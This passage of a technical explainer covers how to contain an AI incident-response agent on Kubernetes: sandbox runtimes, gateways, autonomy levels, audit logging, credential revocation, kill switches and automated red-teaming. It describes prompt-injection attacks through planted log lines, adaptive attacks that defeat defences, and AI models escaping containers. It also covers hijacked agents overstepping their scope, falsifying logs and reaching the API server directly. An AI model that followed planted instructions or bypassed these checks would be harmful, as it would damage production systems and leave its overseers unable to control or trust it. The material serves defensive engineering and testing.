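Podala Narasimha also recommends that log tools remove keys and personal data before returning results, so that the agent never receives them and can't leak them. As with AIOpsShield, this may occasionally remove the text that explains the fault.

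### Containers share a kernel

All ordinary containers on a node share one kernel, the core of the operating system, even though each container looks like a separate computer to the programs inside it. Programs use the kernel through system calls, for example to open a file or start another program. An attacker who exploits a flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls may be able to break out of the container and take over the node. They can then read the tokens and data of every other pod on it.

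*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products for running AI-generated code. In the one product that used ordinary containers, a program saw the same kernel version as the host and could reach 11 of 14 kernel features that attackers have used in past escapes. An attack on a reachable feature may still fail, because the kernel may have the relevant fix. Kubernetes containers can also have stronger defaults than this product. For example, the restricted Pod Security Standard requires a filter on system calls.

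Red Hat demonstrated a container escape using a web application that runs AI-generated code. Malicious code broke out of an ordinary container and read secrets from the cluster, but a separate VM contained it. Red Hat sells the VM-based product and doesn't identify the weakness that the code exploited, so the demonstration shows what an escape can lead to but not how likely one is. In March 2026, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that leading AI models could find and exploit weaknesses that the researchers had added to containers. Their updated paper adds that Claude Mythos Preview saturated the benchmark.

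An attacker's access to system calls depends on what the checkout agent can run. If the agent can only call a few tools with fixed arguments, text planted in a log gives the attacker no direct way to make system calls. If it can write and run diagnostic scripts, the attacker can try any system call the container permits.

### gVisor and Kata Containers

gVisor and Kata Containers both put another layer between untrusted code and the node's kernel. A pod selects one of them through its `runtimeClassName` setting, and the container's image usually doesn't need to change.

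gVisor is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When code in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and usually handles it itself. It passes only a limited set of its own calls to the node's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 kinds of system call that gVisor could make to the host, and code inside gVisor could reach five of the 14 risky features.

gVisor doesn't separate everything. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that it doesn't necessarily make a private copy of each file that comes from the host. Containers may therefore still share cached file data, which can leak information about what another container is doing. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so some programs don't run in it, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

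Kata Containers runs each pod in a small VM with its own kernel. An attacker who exploits that kernel is still inside the VM and needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the VM, to reach the node. This is generally a stronger barrier than gVisor's, but the VM needs more memory and takes longer to start than an ordinary container.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
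| Kernel that handles the code's system calls | The node's | gVisor, which makes limited calls to the node's | The VM's own |
| What an attacker has to defeat | The node's kernel | gVisor, and usually the node's kernel too | The VM's kernel and the software that runs the VM |
| Main cost | None extra | Slower system calls and some incompatible programs | More memory and slower start-up |

Measurements of the overhead are limited. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and makes sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. The paper gives no method for these figures, and the Kubernetes design was still a migration target, so they are best treated as estimates. A few milliseconds would hardly matter to an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response. Slower file access could matter more to a coding agent that compiles large programs.

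*Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) used the web server nginx to compare container systems for ARM processors, including Kata. Kata handled the fewest requests per second for almost every file size. But a busy web server is a poor model for the checkout agent because the agent spends most of its time waiting.

Neither gVisor nor Kata limits where a pod can connect or what its credentials can do. If a hijacked agent has a Kubernetes token and network access to the API server, it can use them just as easily from inside a VM.

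### The Agent Sandbox project

Agent Sandbox is an open-source Kubernetes project for managing environments where agents run code. It adds an object called a Sandbox, which represents a single pod with a stable name and optional storage. The project's controller creates the pod and can pause, resume or delete it.

Despite its name, Agent Sandbox doesn't isolate code itself. It leaves that to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata, according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*. If nobody selects one, the code runs in an ordinary container on the node's kernel. Red Hat warns that Agent Sandbox alone is not a hardened security boundary.

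The following Sandbox is for a diagnostic script that the checkout agent wrote. It is adapted from an example by Podala Narasimha and uses the project's newer `v1beta1` format.

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
  name: checkout-diagnosis
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
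      containers:
      - name: runner
        image: registry.example/python@sha256:<digest>
        securityContext:
          runAsNonRoot: true
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
        resources:
          limits: {cpu: "1", memory: 1Gi}
```

The script runs in gVisor without a Kubernetes token or administrator rights, and it can't change the files in its image. Resource limits stop it from using up the node's processors and memory. Podala Narasimha also gives such sandboxes no outside network access. With these restrictions, a malicious script has no credentials to steal and no direct way to send data out. Its output still returns to the agent and may contain text that influences the agent's next step.

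The agent shouldn't create Sandbox objects itself. A Sandbox contains a full pod specification, so permission to create one is similar to permission to create a pod. An attacker who controls the agent could leave out gVisor or choose a more powerful ServiceAccount. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, a separate tool server requests the sandboxes. If that server uses a fixed template and accepts only the script from the agent, the attacker can't change these settings.

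Starting a pod takes about a second, according to Kubernetes, and a VM or a large image can add to this. Agent Sandbox can reduce the wait with a warm pool, a set of sandboxes already running. When the tool server submits a claim, the controller assigns one of these sandboxes to the claim and starts another to refill the pool. The waiting sandboxes use memory even when no agent needs them. For checkout, an extra second at the start of an investigation may be better than paying for idle sandboxes.

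The project also lets a sandbox keep its files and resume later, which suits a coding assistant that works on one codebase for days. Keeping files would be a risk for the checkout agent, since a malicious file from one incident could affect the next. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session.

### Differences between EKS, AKS and GKE

A team's cloud provider determines how much of this the team has to install. The table is based on Podala Narasimha's comparison from October 2026.

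| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor or Kata | The team installs and maintains one | Managed Kata, on nodes that run Azure Linux | Managed gVisor |
| Agent Sandbox | Open-source version | Open-source version | Managed version with warm pools, which blocks network access by default |
| Hostname egress rules | Requires Cilium or an egress proxy | A paid add-on that requires Azure's Cilium-based networking | Included with Google's Dataplane V2 networking |

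Hostname rules on AKS may slow down pods that make more than about 1,000 requests per second, which an incident-response agent is unlikely to do. On GKE, each hostname can have at most 50 addresses. Cloud providers add features quickly, so a team on EKS should check Amazon's current documentation before building its own replacement for something in the table.

A team that installs gVisor or Kata itself also has to keep it up to date, because an old version may contain published flaws that let an attacker escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that some sandbox products used current versions of their isolation software, while at least one was more than 471 days behind. A team without time to install updates promptly may be better off with a managed runtime, even if it would otherwise prefer a different one.

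## How are the controls combined, and how is an agent stopped?

No single control is enough for the checkout agent, because an admission rule can't restrict what the agent reads and a gateway can't check a request that bypasses it. Podala Narasimha therefore combines these controls in a reference architecture, an arrangement of components that a team can adapt to its own cluster.

### From alert to approved restart

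The architecture splits the work, as described earlier, between a reader agent that summarises logs and metrics and a planner agent that decides on repairs. This follows an argument by the programmer Simon Willison and by Meta that a prompt injection usually does serious harm only when one session combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or make changes. The reader receives untrusted text, but its tools are read-only and it has no outside network access. The planner can request changes but never receives the raw logs.

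| Step | Identity on the request | What would stop an order to scale checkout to zero |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the planner | The alerting service | Nothing yet |
| The reader fetches logs through the gateway | The reader, then the log tool server | The gateway allows the reader only to read |
| The reader sends the planner a summary | The reader | The summary should present the order as quoted text |
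| The planner asks the gateway for a change | The planner | The gateway refuses a count of zero and holds a restart for approval |
| An on-call engineer approves the restart | The engineer | The approval covers only that restart |
| The tool server sends the change to the API server | The tool server, or the engineer through impersonation | RBAC and the admission policy |

Between the last two steps, the gateway exchanges a token and forwards the approved call. The walkthrough doesn't specify whose name the new token carries. Since an alert started the work, not a person, the approving engineer is the natural choice.

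Podala Narasimha claims that the planted line would have to get past three independent enforcement points: the division between reader and planner, the gateway's policy and the admission policy. The division is weaker than the other two because the reader's summary could repeat a false diagnosis. The printed admission policy doesn't cover the tool server's account, so the gateway's policy is the only dependable barrier until the team closes that gap.

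The paper reports no measured attack rates or overheads, and its table of which layers stop which threats is the author's own assessment. One experiment it proposes for later would disable the upper controls and check that each lower one prevents the harm on its own. That test would probably have revealed the mismatch in the admission policy.

CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes a security platform that uses separate agents to detect, analyse, fix and report threats. Each agent runs as its own Deployment with its own identity.

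### Three ways to let the agent make changes

The checkout agent could also call the API server itself, under a narrow Role. Or it could just propose edits to a Git repository. A person then reviews each proposal before a program such as Argo CD or Flux applies it to the cluster.

| | Direct API access | Tool servers behind a gateway | Reviewed Git changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Almost immediate, plus any wait for approval | As long as the review takes, plus the time to apply the change |
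| Attribution | The audit log names the agent, but not who asked or why | The gateway's log names the agent and the user, but the audit log may name only the tool server | Git names the author and the reviewer, but the audit log names the program that applied the change |
| Components to trust | The Kubernetes control plane | The control plane, identity provider, gateway, policy engine and tool server | The control plane, Git service and the program that applies changes |
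| Effect of one mistake | An extra role binding gives an attacker more power at once | A gap in the gateway's policy is harmless if an admission policy covers the tool server, but an excessive Role on the tool server affects every agent that uses it | If the agent can merge its own proposals, it gains the power of the program that applies them |

Direct access has the fewest parts, so it's a reasonable choice for an agent that only reads. It's less suitable for repairs because the API server can't hold a request until someone approves it or count earlier restarts.

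InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a working system of this kind, in which diagnostic agents run under their own ServiceAccounts. To let an agent restart pods, its sample configuration lists the verbs `patch` and `delete` for pods, logs and events. If a team turned that list into one RBAC rule, the direct grant would be too wide, because restarting a pod by deleting it requires only `delete` on pods. An attacker could then patch a running pod to use a different image, which would run under that pod's ServiceAccount, or delete events that investigators might need.

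Git review is the best route for lasting changes, such as a new image or a different minimum number of copies, because Git records each change and the team can reverse it. But a reviewer can miss a subtly harmful edit, and review may take too long when a service is losing sales. For checkout, it is sensible to send log queries and restarts through tool servers and everything else through Git.

### Autonomy levels and budgets

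Podala Narasimha sets the agent's freedom by environment and type of action:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change or do a trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, with a person merging the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

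Restarting checkout is a change in production, so it needs approval. Scaling checkout to zero is also classed as a change, even though it would affect customers the same way as deleting it. The levels therefore need rules about arguments too. Automatic changes in development are safe only if the development environment holds no production credentials and has no route to production.

Budgets limit how much an agent can do even when each action is permitted. Podala Narasimha recommends limits for each agent and session on tool calls, changes within a period, model tokens and spending. A circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. It trips after repeated failed repairs to the same object, after repeated policy denials, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that raised the alert.

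The last condition applies when a database fault is causing checkout's errors. The first restart doesn't lower the error rate, so the breaker can trip before a second restart. An attacker could exploit this by sending bad requests to keep the error rate high, which would shut the agent out of the incident. That is better than letting the agent restart checkout repeatedly, but the team needs an engineer who can take over.

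InfoQ describes a system that limits how many times an agent can go through a cycle of forming a hypothesis, looking for evidence and revising the hypothesis. The system stops a simple investigation after eight cycles and a complex one after 15, or earlier if the count reaches twice the 95th percentile for successful investigations of that type. The agent then passes its evidence to a person. Each investigation runs as a Kubernetes Job, which Kubernetes ends after 15 minutes even if the agent hasn't finished.

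InfoQ estimates that the model costs 15 to 40 cents for a simple investigation, and that a complex one costs $2 to $6 in total. Its monthly estimate of $3,000 to $9,000 for 50 investigations a day assumes that all of them are complex. A budget based on this figure would probably be high enough for a runaway agent's spending to go unnoticed, so a limit on each investigation is more useful.

### From observation to autonomous operation

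The autonomy table doesn't indicate when a particular agent deserves more freedom. InfoQ bases that on the agent's record, in four phases:

1. In shadow mode, the agent investigates real incidents, but its conclusions go only to people who check them afterwards.
2. As a read-only assistant, it presents a diagnosis and its evidence to the on-call engineer.
3. In limited remediation, it makes low-risk repairs, such as restarting a pod, with an engineer's approval.
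4. In autonomous operation, it resolves routine incidents alone and escalates the rest.

| Promotion | Minimum record | Required results |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to 2 | 100 incidents in at least three technical domains | Over 95% of diagnoses correct and no attempted unsafe action |
| Phase 2 to 3 | 150 incidents | Engineers agree with over 90% of diagnoses and accept over 80% with minimal edits, and no recommendation is out of scope |
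| Phase 3 to 4 | 100 approved repairs | Over 99% completed, under 1% reversed and over 95% of escalations correct |

The operations lead and the platform owner must also agree to the final promotion. An agent moves back one phase if its accuracy falls below 92% over 30 days, if people reverse more than 2% of its repairs, or if it acts outside its permitted scope.

The same agent program runs in every phase. Promoting the agent to the next phase changes its ServiceAccount, its network rules and its permissions in HashiCorp Vault, a system that stores secrets and issues credentials. People review these changes in Git. With four phases and three environments, the team must maintain 12 sets of permissions, and one forgotten temporary exception can undo the whole scheme. InfoQ therefore recommends using Argo CD to detect and reverse differences between the cluster and the configuration in Git.

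A hundred repairs is a small sample for the final promotion. To complete more than 99% of exactly 100 repairs, the agent has to complete all of them. An agent that fails 2% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of doing this (0.98¹⁰⁰). InfoQ gives the thresholds but no results for agents evaluated against them, and it advises each team to choose its own numbers.

A more serious weakness is that ordinary incidents don't test resistance to attack. The checkout agent could diagnose 100 real faults correctly and still follow the first planted instruction it reads. A team should add planted instructions to the incidents in each phase, and keep the limits on arguments and repetition after the last promotion.

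### Two weeks with Kagenti

Published trials of these controls on running agents are rare. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes one from January 2026, in which a Red Hat engineer spent two weeks deploying agents on an early version of Kagenti. The trial used two agent frameworks and gave agents the roles of coordinator, worker and critic.

The identity and network controls worked. Kagenti gave each agent a SPIFFE certificate and renewed it without manual setup. A proxy on each node enforced mutual TLS, so the agents' pods didn't need their own proxies. When the engineer tried to contact an agent from an unauthorised namespace, the proxy reset the connection before any web request reached the agent.

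The same proxy did not enforce a rule limiting agents to certain types of web request, because it checks connections but not their contents. Enforcing that rule requires an additional proxy. Any agent in the permitted namespace could also call any other, so a hijacked worker could have contacted the coordinator and the critic.

Several other functions were missing or broken:

| Area | Problem in the trial | Consequence for an operator |
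|---|---|---|
| Traces | Two configuration mismatches discarded them without an error message | The audit trail had gaps that nobody would notice |
| Measurements | No token counts, costs or alerts for each agent | The platform couldn't support spending budgets |
| Updates | A new image version in the agent's record didn't reach the running agent | A security fix might appear to be in place when it wasn't |
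| Discovery | Agents couldn't find one another, so the engineer entered their addresses by hand | Each change to an address needed manual work |
| Orchestration | Nothing sequenced tasks or handled failures across agents | The team had to build this itself |

A release soon after the trial replaced the custom agent record with ordinary Deployments and added discovery through Agent Cards, files that describe agents' skills. Discovery creates a risk because, as Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) points out, nothing inherently connects a card to the program that presents it. The new release can verify a card's signature through SPIRE. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Red Hat's commercial AI platform also uses SPIFFE identities and short-lived tokens.

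Red Hat, which makes Kagenti, concluded that it was ready for production with single agents, which is generous for an alpha release. The agent code in the article lists no tools, so the trial shows that agents can receive identities and communicate safely, but not that Kagenti can control what they do to a cluster.

### Joining the logs

Finding out why checkout restarted requires more than one log. The gateway's log records the alert, the agent and the approval, while the API server's audit log records the change and the account that made it. The table lists the fields a combined record needs, assuming Priya approved the restart and the tool server impersonated her.

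| Question | Source | Value for the restart |
|---|---|---|
| What started the work? | Gateway log | The alert's ID |
| Which agent asked? | Gateway log, from the workload identity | The planner |
| Who approved it? | Gateway log, from the verified login | Priya |
| Which account sent the change? | `user` in the audit log | The tool server's ServiceAccount |
| For whom? | `impersonatedUser` in the audit log | Priya |
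| What changed? | `objectRef` and `requestObject` in the audit log | Checkout's Deployment and the contents of the request |

The gateway can create an ID for each call and pass it to the tool server, which sends it to the API server in a header called `Audit-ID`. The same ID then appears in both logs, so they can be joined. According to Kubernetes' *audit_init.go*, the API server generates an ID only if the caller hasn't supplied one, and returns the ID with its response. Red Hat's *make oauth-proxy send audit ID with its requests* describes adding this header to requests from a login proxy for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, because requests had been failing and the developers couldn't tell which ones had reached the API server.

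If the tool server instead recorded the ID that the API server generates, a connection failure before the response arrived could leave a change with no ID in the gateway's log. Creating the ID in the gateway beforehand avoids this, but a compromised tool server could reuse the ID of an approved restart for a different request. The program that joins the logs should therefore also compare the time, action and object, and raise an alert if one ID appears on two requests.

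Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that a caller can invent the software name and all but the last source address recorded in the audit log. The `user` field is more reliable because it comes from authentication. For a ServiceAccount, this field can also include the token's ID, so an investigator can search for every request that used a stolen token.

The API server records nothing by default. An audit policy determines how much detail to keep, and the first matching rule applies:

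```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
rules:
- level: Request
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
  resources:
  - group: "apps"
    resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
  namespaces: ["prod-payments"]
- level: Metadata
```

The first rule logs the contents of changes to Deployments, such as a new replica count. The second logs only metadata for all other requests. Using the `Request` level everywhere would copy the contents of new Secrets into the log.

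Neither log covers what happens inside a sandbox. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports a claim by the security company Sysdig that about seven processes are visible at the kernel level for every action in an agent's own log. The ratio shows how little detail an agent's log contains. It isn't evidence that agents hide anything, because one harmless shell command can start several processes. However, an attacker who controls the agent can falsify its log. Tools such as Falco and Tetragon record activity in the kernel, outside the agent's control. Tetragon can also kill a process, for example if it tries to open a ServiceAccount token in a sandbox that shouldn't have one.

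The Kagenti trial is a good reason to test the whole record before relying on it. An engineer can send a harmless call through the agent and check that it appears in every log under the same ID.

### Credentials that outlive the pod

If an attacker controls an agent and an engineer deletes its pod, the pod's token can keep working for about 90 seconds by default, for example if the node has stopped responding. The API server stops accepting the token when the pod's record disappears, or 60 seconds after the recorded deletion time if the record remains. Kubernetes sets that time to the end of the pod's grace period, which is 30 seconds by default.

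Services that check tokens offline don't detect the deletion. HashiCorp's *Use Kubernetes for OIDC authentication* describes two ways Vault can accept ServiceAccount tokens. The JWT method checks tokens offline, so it accepts a revoked token until the token expires. The Kubernetes method submits the token to the API server, which rejects it if it has been revoked.

The table shows the longest time a stolen token could remain useful after the engineer's command, ignoring any allowance for differences between clocks.

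| How the service verifies the token | 10-minute token | 1-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| The API server checks it on each use | About 90 seconds | About 90 seconds |
| The service checks it offline | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| The service checks it offline, then issues its own one-hour credential | 1 hour 10 minutes | 2 hours |

The second row assumes that the kubelet renewed the token just before the deletion. Because the kubelet replaces a token after 80% of its lifetime, a ten-minute token normally has between two and ten minutes left, and a one-hour token has between 12 minutes and an hour. The third row assumes that the attacker exchanges the token just before it expires, which is possible with the cloud exchanges described earlier. In that case, shortening the ServiceAccount token from an hour to ten minutes reduces the attacker's access by only 50 minutes, so the team should also shorten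 the lifetime of the credentials that the other service issues.

The token that Kubernetes automatically mounts in a pod expires after a year by default. If a service that validates tokens offline accepts it, an attacker may keep access for almost that long after the pod is deleted. Each outside service should therefore require a token with its own audience.

Deleting the pod doesn't end several other credentials either:

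| Credential | How to end it early |
|---|---|
| A ServiceAccount token bound to a node | Delete the node's record or the ServiceAccount |
| A ServiceAccount token in a Secret, which never expires | Delete the Secret |
| Cloud credentials that the agent has already obtained | Remove the permissions of the cloud role |
| A SPIFFE or pod certificate | Remove the agent's name from each service's access rules |
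| A token that lets the agent act for a user | Block it at the gateway and the services that accept it |

An operator can cancel short-lived tokens early by deleting and re-creating the ServiceAccount, according to Kubernetes. The API server then rejects all the old account's tokens because the new account has a different unique ID. This also stops the agent's other sessions. Tenable warns that this method fails if an administrator has turned off the `service-account-lookup` setting, which is on by default, because the API server then accepts tokens from deleted accounts.

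### Shutting down the checkout agent

Podala Narasimha recommends a kill switch, a single rehearsed action that removes the agent's identity, stops its pods, isolates its network and ends its gateway sessions. For the checkout agent, the script could work in this order:

1. Block the agent at the gateway and cancel any calls that are waiting for approval.
2. Remove its role bindings and cloud permissions, which limits even tokens that are still valid.
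3. Scale its Deployment to zero or delete its Job.
4. Revoke the credentials that outside services have issued to it.

If a Deployment manages the pod, deleting only the pod won't stop the agent, because Kubernetes will start a replacement with a fresh token. Normal deletion also includes a grace period, during which a hijacked program can keep working. An engineer can force an immediate deletion, which removes the pod's record and invalidates its token at the API server, but the program may keep running if its node has lost contact with the cluster.

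Network isolation also needs preparation. NetworkPolicies are additive, so a new policy that permits nothing won't override the agent's existing one. The script has to remove the existing permissions while keeping a policy that denies all other traffic, or use network software that supports explicit deny rules, such as Cilium.

In Podala Narasimha's published design, revoking an agent's identity may not fully stop it if its pod keeps running. Podala Narasimha argues that revocation is enough because every action passes through a checkpoint, but the design also lets the agent contact its model provider directly. Cloud credentials the agent already holds could keep working there, and an attacker could use the connection to send out data or run up costs. Routing model requests through the gateway would close this gap.

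Investigators may want to keep the pod, since deleting it destroys the agent's memory and temporary files, but its token stays valid while the pod exists. Re-creating the ServiceAccount solves this by invalidating the token at the API server without deleting the pod, as long as the network isolation is already in place.

Stopping the agent doesn't reverse anything it has done. Someone could still merge a harmful proposal that it left in Git, and Argo CD would apply it. The team has to close those proposals and use the combined log to find changes the agent completed. It also has to restore the agent's stored notes to a copy from before the attack, because otherwise a new agent could start with the attacker's instruction in its memory.

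## How does automated red-teaming test access controls?

Automated red-teaming uses software to generate, run and score attacks on a system. For the checkout agent, these tests can show whether the gateway, the admission policy and the other controls block harmful requests while still allowing legitimate repairs.

### Five kinds of test

Teams can test an agent's access controls in several ways, and some of them involve no attack at all.

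| Test | What it does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration scan | Compares settings with a list of known problems | The agent's account can read Secrets | Whether a rule that isn't on the list is right |
| Policy unit test | Sends a made-up request to one rule | The policy refuses a count of zero | Whether the gateway consults the policy |
| Fixed injection benchmark | Runs the agent on attacks written in advance | How two models or defences compare on the same attacks | How the agent handles an attack written for it |
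| Adaptive attack | Revises each attack after seeing the result | Whether a defence withstands an attacker who studies it | That no better attack exists |
| Assumed compromise | Replaces the model with a program that sends harmful calls | What a hijacked agent can do | How often an attacker gets that far |

*Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) cites two existing Kubernetes scanners, Trivy, which checks for vulnerabilities, and KubeHound, which maps attack paths through a cluster. Some vendors now sell similar checks as red-teaming. Help Net Security's *Tigera introduces unified control plane for Kubernetes-based AI agent security* describes a "Red Team Agent" that continuously looks for misconfigurations and weak security settings. That sounds closer to a configuration scan than to an adaptive attack, and the announcement gives no test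 results.

The short unit test below checks that the gateway's OPA policy refuses a replica count of zero sent as text.

```rego
package agent.tools_test
import rego.v1
import data.agent.tools

test_text_zero_is_denied if {
  tools.decision == "deny" with input as {
    "agent": "incident-agent",
    "tool": "k8s_scale",
    "args": {
      "namespace": "prod-payments",
      "deployment": "checkout",
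      "replicas": "0"
    }
  }
}
```

It needs neither a model nor a cluster, so a team can run it after every change to the policy.

Fixed benchmarks are useful for comparing defences, but they have repeatedly made them look stronger than they are. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences with attacks adapted to each one, and all eight failed, with attack success rates above 50%. Narisetty and colleagues cite a later study of twelve defences in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most.

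The number of turns in a test also affects its results. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) describes 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the agent's earlier responses and changes its approach. The attack success rate on the attacker's first turn was 0% to 1%, so a one-turn test would have made every agent look almost equally safe.

Assumed compromise applies Podala Narasimha's threat model directly. The tester doesn't have to fool the model first.

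### The automated loop

An adaptive test repeats four steps:

1. **Generate.** An attacking program writes a scenario.
2. **Run.** The test software creates a new cluster, installs the agent and its controls, and starts the task.
3. **Score.** A separate program compares the cluster's final state with the expected one.
4. **Revise.** The attacking program receives the result and writes the next scenario, and the test software deletes the cluster.

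*CART* (2026) uses a language model for the first step. The model's prompt contains a profile of the target, the available tools and the current state of the testing. The model writes a legitimate task and an attack, then describes what a failure would look like and how a safe agent would finish the task. Writing these descriptions before the run makes the scoring less open to interpretation.

Each run needs a new cluster because state can carry over. For example, the checkout gateway blocks a fourth restart within an hour, so if three test runs had already restarted checkout, it would block the next attack for an unrelated reason. Notes the agent saved in an earlier run could also change its behaviour. *INFUSE* starts every run in a fresh container and limits the run's cost and number of turns.

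In the test with the planted log line, the scoring program would read checkout's replica count, image and ServiceAccount from the API server. Those fields don't show whether data was stolen, so the test network also needs a server that stands in for the attacker's and records anything it receives.

Scoring from the agent's text is less reliable. In *Pentest Tests* (2026), 22 models tried to steal a private key from six deliberately misconfigured clusters. The software counted a run as successful if it found a particular string, and ten of the 132 runs were false positives. In some of these, the model had read the test's configuration file, which contained the string. Several other runs reached the key through the test machine instead of the weakness under test. *Dearbhadh* (2026), the project's overview, concludes that string matching is not enough to verify success.

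When the final state doesn't show whether an attack succeeded, a model can act as the judge, for example by deciding whether planted text influenced a written diagnosis. *INFUSE* uses a model judge alongside its check of the final state, and doesn't count an agent as compromised just for noticing or quoting an attack. However, its judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also one of the models under test. A model judge also reads the planted text, which could influence its verdict.

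Red-team software also needs isolation. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) tested ten AI systems that carry out attacks and found that a hostile target could attack them back. In one system, an attacker who could run code on the worker could take over the component that directs it, because the two were poorly separated. Red-team software should therefore hold no production credentials and have no route out of the test environment.

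### A test matrix for checkout

The matrix below covers the main controls in the checkout design. Each row changes one property of an otherwise acceptable request.

| Test | Request | Control that should decide | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong user | Jo asks the agent to restart checkout | The API server's check of Jo's permissions | Refused, and no pod restarts |
| Wrong namespace | The agent tries to restart a service outside prod-payments | The gateway's policy, then RBAC | Refused |
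| Forbidden argument | The agent tries to scale checkout to 0, to the text "0" and to 1 | The gateway's policy, then the admission policy | All three refused |
| Expired token | The agent requests logs with an expired token | Authentication at the gateway | Refused, and no logs returned |
| Altered tool description | The metrics server changes its description after review | The gateway's hash check | The gateway blocks the server |
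| Legitimate task | Priya asks for a restart, and an engineer approves it | All of them | Checkout restarts with the same number of copies |

The last row is essential because a broken tool server would pass all the others. For the same reason, each expected refusal needs a matching request that should succeed. If Jo's restart fails and Priya's identical one works, Jo's permissions are the likely reason. If both fail, the test doesn't show whether Jo's permissions had any effect.

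The expired-token test is easy to get wrong, because the automatically mounted token lasts a year by default. The tester should request a ten-minute token and wait until it expires.

Controls that overlap need separate tests, or the first one will hide a fault in the second. Suppose the tool server runs as `checkout-tools` in a namespace called `tools`. An engineer with permission to impersonate it can skip the gateway and test the API server directly:

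```
kubectl scale deployment checkout -n prod-payments --replicas=0 \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:tools:checkout-tools --dry-run=server
```

A server-side dry run goes through authorisation and admission but doesn't store the change. The command should fail with the admission policy's message, but it would succeed with the original match condition, which doesn't cover the tool server. Repeating the command with one copy would show whether the policy enforces a minimum above one or only rejects zero.

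The matrix should include arguments and content as well as users and namespaces. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) tested three permission models for agents that handle company data against five attacks. Despite its name, the paper doesn't test Kubernetes clusters. Role-based rules stopped a sales agent from opening salary records but let an agent email confidential prices because its role included permission to send email.

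### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a team needs to know:

- The attack success rate is the share of attack trials that reach the stated harmful goal.
- Task completion is the share of legitimate tasks that end in the correct state.
- The wrongful denial rate is the share of permitted requests that a control refuses.
- Coverage is the share of the agent's actions that a control evaluates before they take effect.

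A gateway that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and full coverage of the calls it receives, but the agent completes no tasks. A wrongful denial doesn't always make a task fail, because the agent may find another permitted route, and a task can also fail when no control interfered. Teams should count approval requests separately, because a call held for approval is neither a success nor a denial. Narisetty and colleagues include both approval requests and the time a control adds in their proposed test protocol.

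### The model's refusals and the controls' denials

An attack on checkout succeeds only if the model makes the harmful call and the controls let it through:

P(success) = P(model makes the call) × P(controls allow it, if made)

Aljumaily and colleagues found that their task-specific check missed about 2% of the harmful calls that the smaller model attempted and about 9% of the larger model's. The check's success therefore depended partly on which calls the model made, so the two factors need separate scores.

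An attack success rate of zero can also have causes unrelated to access control. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) tested attacks that make an agent send data to a malicious logging tool. The attacks never succeeded in two of the 20 combinations of model and tool server, but in both of those the model, GPT-5, had failed to make any valid tool call. In the other 18, they succeeded 63% to 100% of the time. In *Pentest Tests*, GPT 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 exploited none of the six vulnerable clusters, but OpenAI's filter had blocked GPT 5.5 before it ran a command, and Fable 5 had refused to start.

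If a team records only the final outcome, it may credit the gateway with blocking attacks that never reached it. Switching models could then expose a gap that was already there. For each attack trial, the test should record whether the model made the harmful call, which control, if any, blocked it, and whether the cluster changed.

A model that resists attacks also makes the controls harder to test. If a model ignores 99% of attacks, a thousand trials would send only about ten harmful calls to the gateway, far too few to judge it by. Assumed compromise avoids this because every trial sends a harmful call.

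### How many trials are enough

When no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be above zero. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

At that rate, *n* trials without a success would happen only 2.5% of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson method, which *LogJack* uses for its intervals.

| Independent trials with no success | Upper limit |
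|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 32 | 11% |
| 160 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 3,700 | 0.1% |

In *LogJack*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied none of the planted commands in 160 trials, which puts an upper limit of 2.3% on how often it would copy them. But those trials were 32 attacks repeated five times each. If a model always responds the same way to a given attack, the repeats add no information and the limit is 11%. The right limit is probably between the two. When every attack fails, the results can't show how much responses to the same attack vary, so a team should publish the number of different attacks as well as the number of trials.

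Showing that the attack success rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,700 trials in which no attack succeeds. At InfoQ's estimate of 15 to 40 cents for a simple investigation, running the model for these trials would cost roughly $550 to $1,500. Writing thousands of attacks that differ in more than a few words is harder than paying for the trials.

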